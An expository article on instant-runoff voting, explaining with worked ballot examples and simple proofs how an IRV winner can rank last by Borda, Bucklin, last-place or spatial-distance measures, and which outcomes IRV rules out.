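# How instant-runoff voting can elect a candidate who is weak by other measures of popularity

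## How instant-runoff voting works and what it means to call a candidate weak

Instant-runoff voting (IRV) fills a single office using ballots on which voters rank the candidates. If more than half the voters put the same candidate first, that candidate wins. Otherwise, election officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and move each of those ballots to the next remaining candidate on it. They repeat this until one candidate has a majority of the ballots that still rank a remaining candidate.

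Americans mostly call the method ranked-choice voting, Australians call it preferential voting, and the British call it the alternative vote. India uses it to choose its president and Australia to fill its House of Representatives. In June 2026, the MIT Election Lab counted three counties and 36 American cities that used it, along with Alaska and Maine for statewide races and Hawaii for special federal and county elections. Some of these places are still debating whether to keep it. Alaskans rejected a repeal in November 2026 by 53.5 to 46.5 percent, according to unofficial results reported in *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election* (Percival, 2026). A repeal attempt two years earlier had failed by 743 votes.

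Advocates of IRV say that it elects more representative winners. In *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, McCune and Wilson (2026) ask whether it can also elect the candidate voters like least. It cannot under the two most familiar definitions of "least popular". IRV never elects the plurality loser, the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, because that candidate is eliminated first. Ties aside, it also never elects a Condorcet loser, a candidate who would lose head-to-head against every rival, because the winner must beat the other finalist in the last round. Under several other reasonable definitions, however, IRV can elect the least popular candidate.

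### A count with 19 voters

McCune and Wilson give an example small enough to count by hand. Nineteen voters rank three candidates, A, B and C, as follows.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A | B | C |
| 8 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 1 | C | B | A |

A starts with 6 first-place votes, B with 8 and C with 5. No one has the 10 votes needed for a majority of 19, so C, who has the fewest, is eliminated. Four of C's five supporters ranked A second and the fifth ranked B second, so A, who started in second place, wins 10 to 9. With three candidates, the count never needs more than two rounds, and the winner is always one of the top two in first-place votes.

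The count left many of the rankings unused. All eight voters who put B first preferred C to A, but the count never reached that preference because B stayed in until the end. A does much worse on scores that use every ranking.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First places | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Borda score | 16 | 23 | 18 |
| First plus second places | 10 | 15 | 13 |
| Last places | 9 | 4 | 6 |

A wins the election and is the weakest of the three on every line but the top one.

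### What the scores measure

The Borda score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century founder of voting theory. With three candidates, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place none, and the Borda loser is the candidate with the lowest total. A's six first places and four second places make 16. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* explains that the score also equals the total votes a candidate would receive across all head-to-head contests. A would get 10 votes against B and 6 against C, again making 16. The score therefore measures breadth of support, meaning how often voters prefer the candidate to a rival. It requires full rankings, and it counts the step from first to second as equal to the step from second to third, however strong the voter's preference at each step.

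Bucklin voting also starts with first places, and a candidate with a majority of them wins. If nobody has a majority, officials add each candidate's second places to their first places, and the candidate with the largest total wins if that total exceeds half the number of voters. The Bucklin loser is the candidate with the lowest total in the round that produces the winner. In the example, B wins in the second round with 15, and A is last with 10. Because a second place counts as much as a first, the total measures acceptability more than enthusiasm. McCune and Wilson use Bucklin voting as a stand-in for approval voting, in which voters mark as many candidates as they like and the candidate with the most marks wins. It is a rough stand-in, because a voter who ranks C second may find C acceptable, or may find C intolerable and A even worse.

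The last-place count, the number of complete ballots that rank a candidate last, comes closest to measuring hostility. The Coombs rule uses this count. It works like IRV but eliminates the candidate with the most last places. In the example, it would eliminate A in the first round, and B would then beat C by 14 to 5.

When ballots are complete and no candidate has a majority of first places, the Bucklin count and the last-place count give the same loser, because a candidate's first and second places equal the total number of ballots minus the candidate's last places (19 − 9 = 10 for A). The two counts can differ when a candidate has a majority. Suppose that 51 of 100 voters rank A first and the other 49 rank A last, and that A's supporters split 26 to 25 over which rival to rank last. A then has both a majority of first places and the most last places, but the Bucklin loser is the candidate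 with the fewest first places, which cannot be A.

*The Grand Junction Plan of City Government and Its Results* (Bucklin, 1911) describes the version of Bucklin voting that Grand Junction, Colorado, first used in November 1909. It differed slightly from the modern definition because officials dropped the lowest candidate before adding the next choices. More than 60 municipalities later adopted the system or a similar one, according to News From The States. Denver voted to adopt it in 1913 and to drop it in 1935, according to the Denver Public Library.

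Several states also tried a form of Bucklin voting in party primaries. FairVote, an organization that campaigns for IRV, reports that in 16 Alabama primary races between 1916 and 1930, an average of only 13 percent of voters marked a second choice. Its explanation is that voters held back because a second choice can help defeat their first choice under Bucklin voting. FairVote has a side in this argument, but the reasoning is sound. IRV ballots don't carry the same risk, because a second choice counts only after the first choice is out. A researcher who computes Bucklin or Borda totals from IRV ballots is therefore scoring rankings that voters made under different incentives, and the Bucklin loser of an IRV election might not have come last if the city had actually held a Bucklin election.

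### Whether A was a bad choice

The 19 voters' head-to-head preferences complicate the case against A. A beats B by 10 to 9, B beats C by 14 to 5, and C beats A by 13 to 6. Each candidate wins one contest and loses one, so there is no Condorcet winner (a candidate who wins every head-to-head contest) and no Condorcet loser. If B had won, as under the Borda and Bucklin counts, ten voters would still have preferred A. The example proves that an IRV winner can be last on three measures at once, but it does not by itself show that IRV produced a bad result, because a majority would have preferred another candidate no matter who won.

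Some theorists would condemn the result anyway. The mathematician Donald Saari, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, holds that voters whose rankings form a perfect cycle cancel one another out, so the remaining voters should decide. Removing four voters of each of the types A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B from the example leaves seven: two A-B-C, four B-C-A and one C-B-A. Among those seven, B has a majority of first places, while A loses to each rival by 5 to 2. On Saari's view, A was therefore the worst choice, and including the other twelve voters obscured this.

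Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proved that a rule that ignores canceling groups in this way cannot always elect the Condorcet winner when there is one. Anyone who judges winners by head-to-head majorities therefore has to reject Saari's argument, and without it the example is inconclusive. Elections in which IRV eliminates a Condorcet winner early are clearer evidence against it, especially in a center squeeze, where that candidate stands between two rivals and has few first-place votes.

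### Ballots that leave candidates out

The 19 voters all ranked every candidate, but real voters often don't. With three candidates, a ballot that ranks two of them implies that the third is last, so the only partial ballots that matter are bullet votes, which rank a single candidate. McCune and Wilson put the median share of bullet votes at about 35 percent in American three-candidate ranked elections, excluding races where one candidate had more than 70 percent of the first-place votes.

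Under IRV, a bullet vote drops out of the count once its candidate is eliminated, so the eventual winner needs a majority only of the ballots that remain. Bucklin voting can count bullet votes without adjustment, but if there are enough of them, nobody may have a majority even after officials add the second choices, and they then add the third choices too. Bullet votes don't provide enough information for the last-place count, since a voter who ranks only B has not revealed whether A or C belongs at the bottom. McCune and Wilson compute this count for complete ballots only.

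The Borda score requires a rule for scoring unranked candidates, and three rules are common. Pessimistic Borda gives each of them 0 points, as if the voter had ranked both last. Optimistic Borda gives each of them 1 point, as if both were second. Average Borda gives each of them half a point, which has the advantage of keeping the total at three points per ballot.

The choice can matter a great deal. Suppose the eight B-C-A voters in the example keep the same opinions but rank only B.

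| Borda treatment | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 16 | 23 | 10 |
| Average | 20 | 23 | 14 |
| Optimistic | 24 | 23 | 18 |

No voter's preferences have changed, and the IRV count is also unchanged, with A winning by 10 to 9. But C is now the Borda loser under all three treatments, and A has the highest score under the optimistic one. A also becomes the Condorcet winner on the ballots cast, because A now beats C by 6 to 5, with eight voters expressing no preference between them. Truncated ballots can make a weak winner look stronger, and in other cases they could do the reverse, so findings from real elections depend partly on how the researcher treats unranked candidates.

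In the table, a bullet vote puts its candidate 2 points ahead of each rival under pessimistic scoring but only 1 point ahead under optimistic scoring. A candidate with many bullet votes therefore tends to look worst under optimistic scoring.

### Distance from the voters

Rankings record the order in which a voter likes the candidates, but not how much the voter likes each one. To study strength of preference, researchers use a spatial model, which places voters and candidates at points on a line or in a plane and has each voter rank the candidates from nearest to farthest. The line might represent the political left-right spectrum, and a second dimension might represent an issue that cuts across it. *How Many Freemasons Are There?* (2020), a paper on another voting mechanism, traces the idea to the economist Harold Hotelling and credits Anthony Downs with its formal development in 1957.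 *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller, 2014) treats it as a common framework for theories of elections and legislatures.

Placing the candidates on a single line restricts how voters can rank them. If L, M and R stand in that order from left to right, a voter who likes L best must rank M second, because R is farther away in the same direction. The same applies to a voter who likes R best, so nobody ranks M last. Preferences are single-peaked if the candidates can be put in one left-to-right order so that every voter's liking rises to a single peak and falls on either side of it. With three candidates, this means that there is at least one candidate whom no voter ranks last. In the 19-voter example, A, B and C are each ranked last by at least one voter, so no left-to-right order fits the ballots.

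Single-peakedness also rules out cycles. By Duncan Black's median voter theorem, when voters and candidates lie on a line, the candidate closest to the median voter beats every other candidate head to head. This guarantee does not hold in two dimensions. If three candidates are at the corners of a triangle, all six rankings are possible somewhere in the plane, including the mix that produced the cycle above.

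Once everybody has a position, it is possible to measure how well a candidate suits the electorate as a whole. McCune and Wilson define the utility a voter *v* gets from a candidate *c* as minus the distance between them, and the candidate's social utility as the sum over all voters:

U(*c*) = −Σ ‖*v* − *c*‖

The minimum-utility candidate is the one with the largest total distance from the voters. This measure includes how strongly voters feel, which rankings don't record, so nobody can calculate it from ranked ballots. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) describes the general problem that voters have utilities of different sizes but can express only an order.

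An example with five voters shows how serious the loss is. On a line, L is at −1, M at 2 and R at 3, with three voters at 0 and two at 10. The three voters at 0 rank the candidates L-M-R, and the two at 10 rank them R-M-L. L has a majority of first places, wins both head-to-head contests and has the best Borda score, 6 against 5 for M and 4 for R. Yet the voters' distances add up to 25 for L, 22 for M and 23 for R, so L has the lowest social utility. If the three voters at 0 move to −1, where L is, every ballot stays the same, but the totals become 22 for L, 25 for M and 26 for R, and L now has the highest social utility.

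### Why no single measure settles the matter

L's case in the original electorate illustrates McCune and Wilson's caution that a Condorcet winner can have the lowest social utility, even though being a Condorcet winner is usually a mark of strength. IRV would elect L there, as would plurality voting, the Borda count, Bucklin voting and any rule that respects head-to-head majorities. Whether electing L is a mistake depends on a moral question. Each of the three voters at 0 is only one unit closer to L than to M, while each of the two at 10 is three units closer to M. A strict majoritarian prefers L because three voters outnumber two, while a utilitarian prefers M to L because the two voters' combined difference of six units outweighs the other three voters' combined difference of three.

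The utilitarian answer also needs an assumption that the majoritarian answer doesn't. According to *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024), majority voting adds up voters' rankings, but adding up welfare requires quantities that are comparable between people. In the spatial model, this means assuming that a unit of distance reduces every voter's welfare by the same amount. If the two voters at 10 care little about politics, L may be the right choice after all.

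Measures based on rankings alone can also disagree about who is strongest. In an example of Condorcet's with 81 voters, one candidate beats another by 41 to 40 and is the Condorcet winner, while the other has the higher Borda score, 109 to 101. Theorists have argued over such cases since the eighteenth century without settling them. Conflicts this sharp may not be typical. *Optimal Voting* (2026) cites experiments with spatial preferences in which the Borda winner typically brings much higher total utility than the winners under other rules. Still, finishing last on one measure is weak evidence that the wrong candidate won. The evidence is stronger when several measures agree, and stronger still when the count could have elected a Condorcet winner instead.

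## What can be proved about which weak candidates can win

The 19-voter example showed that an IRV winner can come last on three measures at once. The next questions are how weak a winner can get and what kinds of preferences make such a result impossible. Answering them takes little more than counting. Every voter below ranks every candidate, except near the end, where bullet votes come up again.

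### The two candidates IRV never elects

The plurality loser, the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, cannot win under instant-runoff voting, because that candidate is either eliminated in the first round or loses immediately to a candidate with a majority. However, a candidate who is tied for the fewest first-place votes can win. Suppose 40 voters rank A first, 30 rank the candidates B-C-A, and 30 rank them C-B-A. If B is eliminated by lot, C receives all of B's ballots and beats A 60 to 40.

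A Condorcet loser can't win either, because the winner must beat at least one rival head-to-head. Grofman and Feld (2004), in *If you like the alternative vote (a.k.a. the instant runoff)*, give a proof that also covers counts that end early, because a candidate with a majority at any stage would beat each remaining rival head-to-head.

McCune and Wilson point out that the guarantee also depends on how ties are broken. Drawing lots preserves it, but eliminating all the tied candidates together does not. In the 40-30-30 electorate, that rule would eliminate both B and C and elect A, although 60 of the 100 voters prefer B to A and 60 prefer C to A.

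Plurality voting, unlike instant-runoff voting, can elect a Condorcet loser. Grofman and Feld think this happened in New York's 1970 Senate race, when the Conservative candidate, James Buckley, won while two more liberal opponents shared about 60 percent of the vote.

The proof also shows that an IRV winner needs to beat only one other candidate head-to-head, the last remaining rival. The winner may lose head-to-head to all the others by wide margins.

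### Why a Condorcet winner is never the Borda loser

A candidate's Borda score equals their total votes across all head-to-head contests, because each ballot gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below them. In *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes*, Saari (1999) says he thinks this fact probably goes back to Borda.

With *m* candidates and *V* voters, each candidate takes part in *m* − 1 contests and the average candidate gets half the votes in each. The average Borda score is therefore *V*(*m* − 1)/2, or one point per voter when there are three candidates. A Condorcet winner gets more than half the votes in every contest, so the winner's Borda score is above the average and can't be the lowest. By the same reasoning, a Condorcet loser always scores below the average.

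Grofman and Feld mention the Nanson rule, which repeatedly eliminates every candidate with a below-average Borda score. A Condorcet winner's score is never below average, so the rule never eliminates one.

A candidate with a majority of first places beats every rival head to head, and so is never the Borda loser. McCune and Wilson prove this for three candidates by adding two inequalities. A quicker proof is that a candidate who gets 2 points from more than half the voters has more than one point per voter, which is above the average score of the three candidates.

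An IRV winner without a first-round majority is sure to win only one head-to-head contest. That win guarantees just over half a point per voter, and the rest of the score can be small.

### A center squeeze, worked in full

Take 100 voters and three candidates.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | F | E | W |
| 26 | W | E | F |
| 25 | E | W | F |

F has 49 first-place votes, W has 26 and E has 25. Nobody has a majority, so E is eliminated. All 25 of E's ballots move to W, who beats F by 51 to 49.

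Although E was eliminated first, E would have beaten either of the others head-to-head, which makes E the Condorcet winner. The 49 F voters and the 25 E voters prefer E to W, so E beats W by 74 to 26. The 26 W voters and the 25 E voters prefer E to F, so E beats F by 51 to 49.

| | F | E | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| First places | 49 | 25 | 26 |
| Borda score | 98 | 125 | 77 |
| First plus second places | 49 | 100 | 51 |
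| Last places | 51 | 0 | 49 |

The candidates fit on a line in the order F, E, W. E is acceptable to both sides and nobody's last choice, but has few first-place votes because the voters on either side prefer F or W. W led E by one vote in the first round, though E would have beaten W by 48 votes head to head. Had two of F's supporters put E first, W would have been eliminated instead and E would have beaten F by 53 to 47. The F voters' preference for E over W was never counted because F reached the final round.

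By majority standards, IRV still did better here than plurality voting, which would have elected F. F is the Condorcet loser, losing both head-to-head contests by 51 to 49. But F has a higher Borda score than W, because F's two losses are narrow, while W's one loss is a landslide.

With three candidates, as McCune and Wilson observe, IRV can miss a Condorcet winner only if that candidate is the plurality loser, the one with the fewest first-place votes. A Condorcet winner who survives the first round either has a majority already or meets one rival in the final and wins. Conversely, if the Condorcet winner is the plurality loser, no rival has a majority of first places, because that rival would then be the Condorcet winner, and so the first round eliminates the plurality loser.

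Together with the result on Borda scores, this means that an IRV winner in a three-candidate race can be the Borda loser only if the first round eliminated a Condorcet winner, as it did E, or if there was no Condorcet winner, as among the 19 voters.

With more candidates, a candidate can be squeezed out despite having the most first-place votes. Grofman and Feld spread voters evenly from 0 to 100 and put five candidates at 9, 29, 50, 71 and 91. If each voter supports the nearest candidate, the first-place shares are 19, 20.5, 21, 20.5 and 19 percent. The candidate at 50 leads and would beat any of the others head to head. But the two outermost candidates are eliminated first, and their votes transfer to the candidates at 29 and 71, who then have 39.5 percent each. The candidate at 50 still has 21 percent and is eliminated next.

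Plurality would have elected the Condorcet winner in that race. Grofman and Feld also prove that when there are four or fewer candidates, preferences are single-peaked and voters are sincere, IRV is at least as likely as plurality to elect the Condorcet winner. Their example shows that this is not guaranteed with five candidates.

### How weak a winner can be

Suppose again that there are three candidates and no first-round majority. Let *w* be the winner's share of first places and *e* the share of the candidate who goes out. Then *e* can't be larger than *w*, or the winner would have gone out instead. And *w* + *e* must exceed one half, because the winner's final majority consists of the winner's own ballots plus, at most, all those of the eliminated candidate. So

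2*w* ≥ *w* + *e* > 1/2, and therefore *w* > 1/4.

With three candidates, more than half the voters prefer the instant-runoff winner to the last rival. More than a quarter put the winner first, and so prefer the winner to the eliminated candidate. These two shares add up to the winner's Borda score, which is therefore above 0.75 points per voter. The average candidate's score is 1.

Fewer than half the voters can rank an IRV winner last. A candidate whom half the voters rank last can at best tie with each rival head to head, and an IRV winner must beat at least one rival. The winner of a three-candidate race is therefore always the first or second choice of a majority, which has some value for anyone who cares about broad acceptability.

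| The winner's | Limit | W, with 100 voters | A, with 19 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First places | more than 1/4 of voters | 26 | 6 |
| Borda score | more than 0.75 per voter | 77 | 16 |
| Last places | fewer than 1/2 of voters | 49 | 9 |

With 100 voters, no IRV winner can do worse than W on any of the three lines, and with 19 voters, none can do worse than A unless there is a tie for elimination.

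The limits loosen as more candidates enter. Each time somebody goes out, the winner gains at most that candidate's current votes, which can't exceed the winner's own current votes. So an elimination can at most double the winner's total. With *m* candidates, *m* − 2 of them go out before the final, and the winner then needs more than half the votes:

2^(*m*−2) · *w* > 1/2, so *w* > 1/2^(*m*−1).

The same doubling argument limits how low the winner's Borda score can be. Every ballot counting for the winner in a given round ranks the winner above the candidate eliminated in that round. The winner's total in that round is therefore a minimum for the winner's head-to-head vote against that candidate. From the final round backward, these totals exceed 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on as shares of the vote. The Borda score is the sum of the head-to-head shares, so with *m* candidates the winner's score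 exceeds 1 − 1/2^(*m*−1).

| Candidates | First-place share above | Borda score per voter above | Average Borda score per voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 7/8 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 15/16 | 2 |
| 10 | 1/512 | 511/512 | 4.5 |

The lower bound on the winner's Borda score stays below one point per voter as candidates are added, while the average score keeps rising. Adding a candidate D between E and W in the center squeeze example produces a winner whose score is close to this bound.

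| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | F | E | D | W |
| 25 | E | D | W | F |
| 14 | W | D | E | F |
| 12 | D | W | E | F |

D goes out first and W rises to 26. E, with 25, goes out next, and W beats F by 51 to 49 in the final round. But W loses head to head against E by 74 to 26 and against D by 86 to 14. W also has the lowest Borda score, 91, against 147 for F, 163 for D and 199 for E.

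*A Comparison of Sequential Ranked-Choice Voting and Single Transferable Vote* (2023) has a similar construction. The leader has just under half the first places and the other candidates split the rest about evenly. The next-to-last candidate collects every transfer and wins. With five candidates for four seats, the single transferable vote, a relative of IRV that fills several seats at once, elects everyone except the IRV winner.

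These proofs set limits on what can happen, but they don't show that such outcomes are likely. McCune and Wilson expect the weakest candidate to win much less often in elections with four or more candidates.

### What a left-to-right order prevents

In the three-candidate squeeze, W was the Borda loser, but F had more last places and fewer first and second places combined. W could not have been the worst on either of those counts, because McCune and Wilson prove that if preferences are single-peaked, a three-candidate IRV winner is never the Bucklin loser and never has the most last places.

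Nobody ranks the middle candidate last, so every ballot ranks one of the two outer candidates last. Unless those two tie, one of them is last on more than half the ballots. That candidate loses head-to-head to every rival and is therefore the Condorcet loser, which IRV never elects.

With complete ballots, IRV can't elect the Bucklin loser either. If nobody has a majority of first places, the Bucklin loser is the candidate with the most last places, who, as already shown, can't win under IRV. If somebody does have a majority, that candidate wins under IRV, and the Bucklin loser is the candidate with the fewest first places.

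The same reasoning shows why the Coombs rule, which eliminates the candidate with the most last places, avoids the center squeeze. In a single-peaked race with three candidates, it removes the Condorcet loser first, so the Condorcet winner reaches the final and wins. In the example, F is eliminated with 51 last places, and E then beats W 74 to 26. Grofman and Feld prove that the Coombs rule elects the Condorcet winner for any number of candidates when preferences are single-peaked.

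When preferences are single-troughed, the reverse of single-peaked, IRV always elects the Condorcet winner, but the Coombs rule may not. Grofman and Feld call preferences single-troughed if each voter's liking falls to a low point along the line and then rises again, so that nobody ranks the middle one of three candidates first. Their example is the American hawks late in the Vietnam War who wanted all-out war but preferred withdrawal to muddling through. Few doves fit this pattern, because few had all-out war as their second choice. Grofman and Feld think single-troughed electorates are much rarer than single-peaked ones.

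A few voters whose preferences don't fit along a line are enough to break the single-peaked result, so how reassuring it is depends on how closely real voters follow one. Here is the center squeeze again with slightly different voters.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | F | E | W |
| 25 | W | E | F |
| 23 | E | W | F |
| 3 | E | F | W |
| 3 | W | F | E |

Only the three voters in the bottom row depart from the order F, E, W. E has 26 first places and is eliminated, and W again beats F by 51 to 49. But W now has the most last places (49, against 48 for F and 3 for E), the fewest first and second places combined (51, against 52 for F and 97 for E), and the lowest Borda score (79, against 98 for F and 123 for E). Head to head, E would have beaten F by 51 to 49 and W by 72 to 28.

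This case is harder to excuse than the one with 19 voters because IRV elected the candidate who was last on three measures even though there was a Condorcet winner. In the 19-voter case, a majority would have preferred some other candidate no matter who won.

### When last places conflict with majority rule

The last-place count can condemn a winner whom almost any other standard would approve. Consider a fuller version of an electorate mentioned earlier.

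| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | A | B | C |
| 25 | A | C | B |
| 25 | B | C | A |
| 24 | C | B | A |

51 voters rank A first, so A beats each rival by 51 to 49. A also has the highest Borda score, with 102 points to B's 100 and C's 98. But 49 voters rank A last, compared with 25 for B and 26 for C.

This happens because A's supporters disagree about whom they like least. They split their 51 last places between two candidates, while A's opponents all rank A last. The same thing can happen with a much larger majority. If 66 of 100 voters put A first and split evenly between B and C for last place, B and C get 33 last places each, and A still gets the most if the other 34 voters all rank A last.

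In a three-candidate election, the candidate with the most last-place votes can be the first choice of at most two-thirds of voters. Each ballot ranks one candidate last, so this candidate must be last on at least a third of the ballots.

A rule that never elected the candidate with the most last places would therefore sometimes have to overrule a majority of nearly two to one. Any rule that always elects a candidate with a majority of first places will, for some sets of ballots, elect the one with the most last places, so this flaw isn't particular to IRV. It seems fairer to count only the failures in which the winner had no first-round majority. When every voter ranks all the candidates, those are the cases in which the winner is the Bucklin loser.

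### How bullet votes change the guarantees

Some of these limits still hold when voters rank only one candidate. An IRV winner still can't be the Condorcet loser, because the proof uses only ballots that rank one finalist above the other. The winner of a three-candidate race still needs more than a quarter of the first-place votes. After transfers, the winner has more votes than the other finalist, and all of the winner's votes come from ballots that ranked either the winner or the eliminated candidate first. Those two candidates therefore had more than half of the first-place votes between them, and the winner had at least as many as the eliminated candidate.

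The Borda guarantees depend on how the researcher scores unranked candidates. Average Borda, which gives them half a point each, treats a voter with no stated preference between two candidates as casting half a vote for each. Under this scoring, a Condorcet winner still gets more than half the votes in every head-to-head contest, so it still scores above the average. McCune and Wilson cite a published proof of this result.

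Under optimistic Borda, even a majority winner can finish last. Suppose 51 voters rank only A, 25 rank B-C-A and 24 rank C-B-A. The A voters each give one point to B and one to C, so A scores 102, B 125 and C 124.

Pessimistic Borda falls in between. A majority winner can't come last, because it still gets more than one point per voter and the average across candidates can't exceed one. But a Condorcet winner without a majority can come last. Suppose 18 voters rank A-B-C, 17 rank A-C-B, 33 rank only B and 32 rank only C. A beats B by 35 to 33 and C by 35 to 32, and also wins the IRV count. But A scores only 70, against 84 for B and 81 for C, because A's voters gave points to B and C, while B's and C's voters gave none to A.

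So a study of real ballots that finds IRV elected an optimistic or pessimistic Borda loser doesn't by itself show that a stronger candidate lost.

### How far scoring rules can disagree

First places, Borda scores and last places all correspond to positional rules, which give a fixed number of points for each place on the ballot. With three candidates, any such rule is equivalent to giving 1 point for a first place, *s* points for a second and none for a third, with *s* between 0 and 1. Plurality voting sets *s* at 0 and the Borda count sets it at one half. Antiplurality sets it at 1, so a candidate gets a point for every ballot that doesn't rank them last.

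In the original three-candidate squeeze, W scores 26 + 25*s*, F scores 49 and E scores 25 + 75*s*, so their order changes as *s*, the weight of a second place, increases.

| Value of *s* | Order of the candidates |
|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | F, W, E |
| 0.02 to 0.32 | F, E, W |
| 0.32 to 0.92 | E, F, W |
| Above 0.92 | E, W, F |

No positional rule would elect W, and most would put W last, so the charge that W was a weak winner doesn't depend on Borda's particular weights. But no IRV winner can be last under every positional rule, because the winner is never last when *s* is 0.

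In *Millions of Election Outcomes from a Single Profile*, Saari worked out which sets of rankings can arise from the same ballots when only the positional rule changes. The maximum for *n* candidates is *n*! − (*n* − 1)! strict rankings, which is four for three candidates and more than three million for ten. According to Saari (2008), in *Mathematics and Voting*, with four or more candidates there are sets of ballots for which every candidate can finish in every place, from first to last, depending on the positional rule.

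With only eleven voters, three scoring rules can each elect a different candidate. In Saari's example, 3 voters rank A-B-C, 2 rank A-C-B, 2 rank B-C-A and 4 rank C-B-A. A wins under plurality, C under Borda and B under antiplurality. IRV eliminates B and elects C by 6 to 5. C is also the Condorcet winner, so IRV does well here even though the scoring rules disagree. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) shows that with three candidates, all positional rules elect the same candidate if plurality and antiplurality do, because every other positional score is a weighted average of those two.

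Anderson, Camara and Pike (2019), in *Positional Voting and Doubly Stochastic Matrices*, give elementary proofs of several of these results. One of them, which other mathematicians proved first, implies that for any plurality ranking and any Borda ranking of three candidates, some set of ballots produces both. They also give an example with 38 voters and four candidates in which the Borda winner has no first places. The ballots show that this candidate would also win every head-to-head contest. IRV would eliminate this candidate first and elect the Borda runner-up, so the candidate IRV elects instead of a Condorcet winner isn't always weak.

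The ranking of candidates by first places also doesn't determine who would win head-to-head. Saari proves that for any positional rule except Borda, any ranking of three candidates can occur with any results in the three head-to-head contests. With three candidates, IRV eliminates the one with the fewest first places and then holds a head-to-head contest between the other two, so it can eliminate a candidate who would have beaten either of them.

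Saari also explains what causes the disagreements. Two voters with opposite rankings, such as F-E-W and W-E-F, cancel out in every head-to-head contest and give each candidate 2 Borda points. Under plurality they don't cancel, because F and W each get one vote and E gets none. Groups of such opposed voters account for all the differences among positional rules. Cyclic groups like those in the 19-voter example have no effect on positional rankings but can change head-to-head results. Without either kind of group, every positional rule and all the head-to-head contests agree, so IRV would elect the Borda winner.

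The two main examples show both effects. Among the 19 voters, A wins the last round only because of the cyclic groups. In the center squeeze, removing 26 pairs of opposed voters leaves 23 who rank F-E-W and 25 who rank E-W-F, so E has a majority of first places and W has none. The 26 pairs put E last in the first round.

Saari concludes that voters with opposite rankings should cancel out, and that the Borda count is right to treat them that way. Anyone who rejects this has to explain why a voter for F-E-W and a voter for W-E-F should together count against E, whom neither ranks last. One possible answer is that a first-place ranking shows real commitment, while a second-place ranking may not. Grofman and Feld report a version of this argument from Robert Richie of the Center for Voting and Democracy (now FairVote), who warned that a Condorcet winner may be a "wishy-washy" candidate with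 little first-round support. It is impossible to tell from the ballots whether E is that sort of candidate or a respected compromise.

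## Worst-case limits on how far the winner can be from the voters

Two sets of theorems address how far an IRV winner can be from the voters in a spatial model. The limits on first places and Borda scores don't determine this, because a candidate with few first places may still be close to almost everyone. One set identifies positions that the winner must come from, and the other limits the winner's total distance from the voters relative to the best candidate's. Both assume that voters rank every candidate sincerely by distance.

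### The protected middle of a line

Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2023), in *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting*, define an exclusion zone as a set of positions that must contain the winner whenever it contains at least one candidate. If voters are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, the interval from 1/6 to 5/6 is an exclusion zone for IRV, however many candidates run and wherever they stand.

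The proof starts when only one candidate, *x*, remains in the zone. If there are rivals on both sides, the nearest ones are below 1/6 and above 5/6, so they are more than 2/3 apart. A candidate between two rivals gets half the gap between them, so *x* gets more than a third of the vote. With at least three candidates left, someone else must have less than a third, so *x* can't be eliminated next. The count therefore eliminates outer candidates until one side is empty, and then *x* has a majority. If no candidate is in the zone at the start, the one closest to the center wins.

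No smaller interval centered on 1/2 has this property. With candidates at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the middle one gets 30 percent of the vote and the others get 35 percent each, so IRV eliminates the middle one and can elect the candidate at 0.2. The theorem allows this outcome, called a center squeeze, because it only rules out passing over a moderate for a candidate in the outer sixth at either end of the line. Any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner would choose the candidate at 0.5.

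Plurality voting offers much less protection. Suppose five candidates stand at 0.12, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9.

| Position | First count (%) | 0.5 out | 0.4 out | 0.9 out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 26 | 26 | 36 | 36 |
| 0.4 | 19 | 24 | – | – |
| 0.5 | 10 | – | – | – |
| 0.6 | 20 | 25 | 39 | 64 |
| 0.9 | 25 | 25 | 25 | – |

Plurality elects the candidate at 0.12 because three moderates split the votes in the middle. IRV reunites most of those votes and elects the candidate at 0.6. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that a candidate anywhere on the line except the two endpoints can become the plurality winner if enough rivals are added around the other candidates. They also show that when candidates take random positions, the plurality winner becomes equally likely to come from any part of the line as the number of candidates grows. Under IRV, a candidate outside the zone can win only if all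 *k* candidates are outside it, which has a probability of (1/3)^*k*, or 1 in 243 with five candidates.

With up to four candidates and any symmetric distribution of voters, the IRV winner is never more extreme than the plurality winner. With five candidates, the IRV winner can be more extreme, as in Grofman and Feld's example.

### When the voters are polarized

The same proof works when voters are not evenly spread, as long as their distribution is symmetric and the last remaining candidate in the zone is sure of more than a third of the vote. If voters are densest in the center, the zone can cover the middle two-thirds of the electorate, with one-sixth of voters on each side.

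If voters are densest at the ends, the zone is wider and the protection is weaker. The zone then starts at 2(*q* − 1/4), where *q* is the point with a third of the voters to its left. For evenly spread voters, *q* is 1/3, so the zone starts at 1/6. If *q* is 0.3, the zone runs from 0.1 to 0.9, and as *q* approaches 1/4, it grows to cover the whole line.

When *q* is below 1/4, the guarantee reverses. A candidate at 0.5 with rivals at 0 and 1 gets the voters between 1/4 and 3/4. If more than a third of the electorate is in each outer quarter of the line, the center candidate gets less than a third, and would get even less if the rivals were closer to the middle. If *q* is 0.2, for example, nobody between 0.4 and 0.6 can win as long as there is a candidate on each side of that interval.

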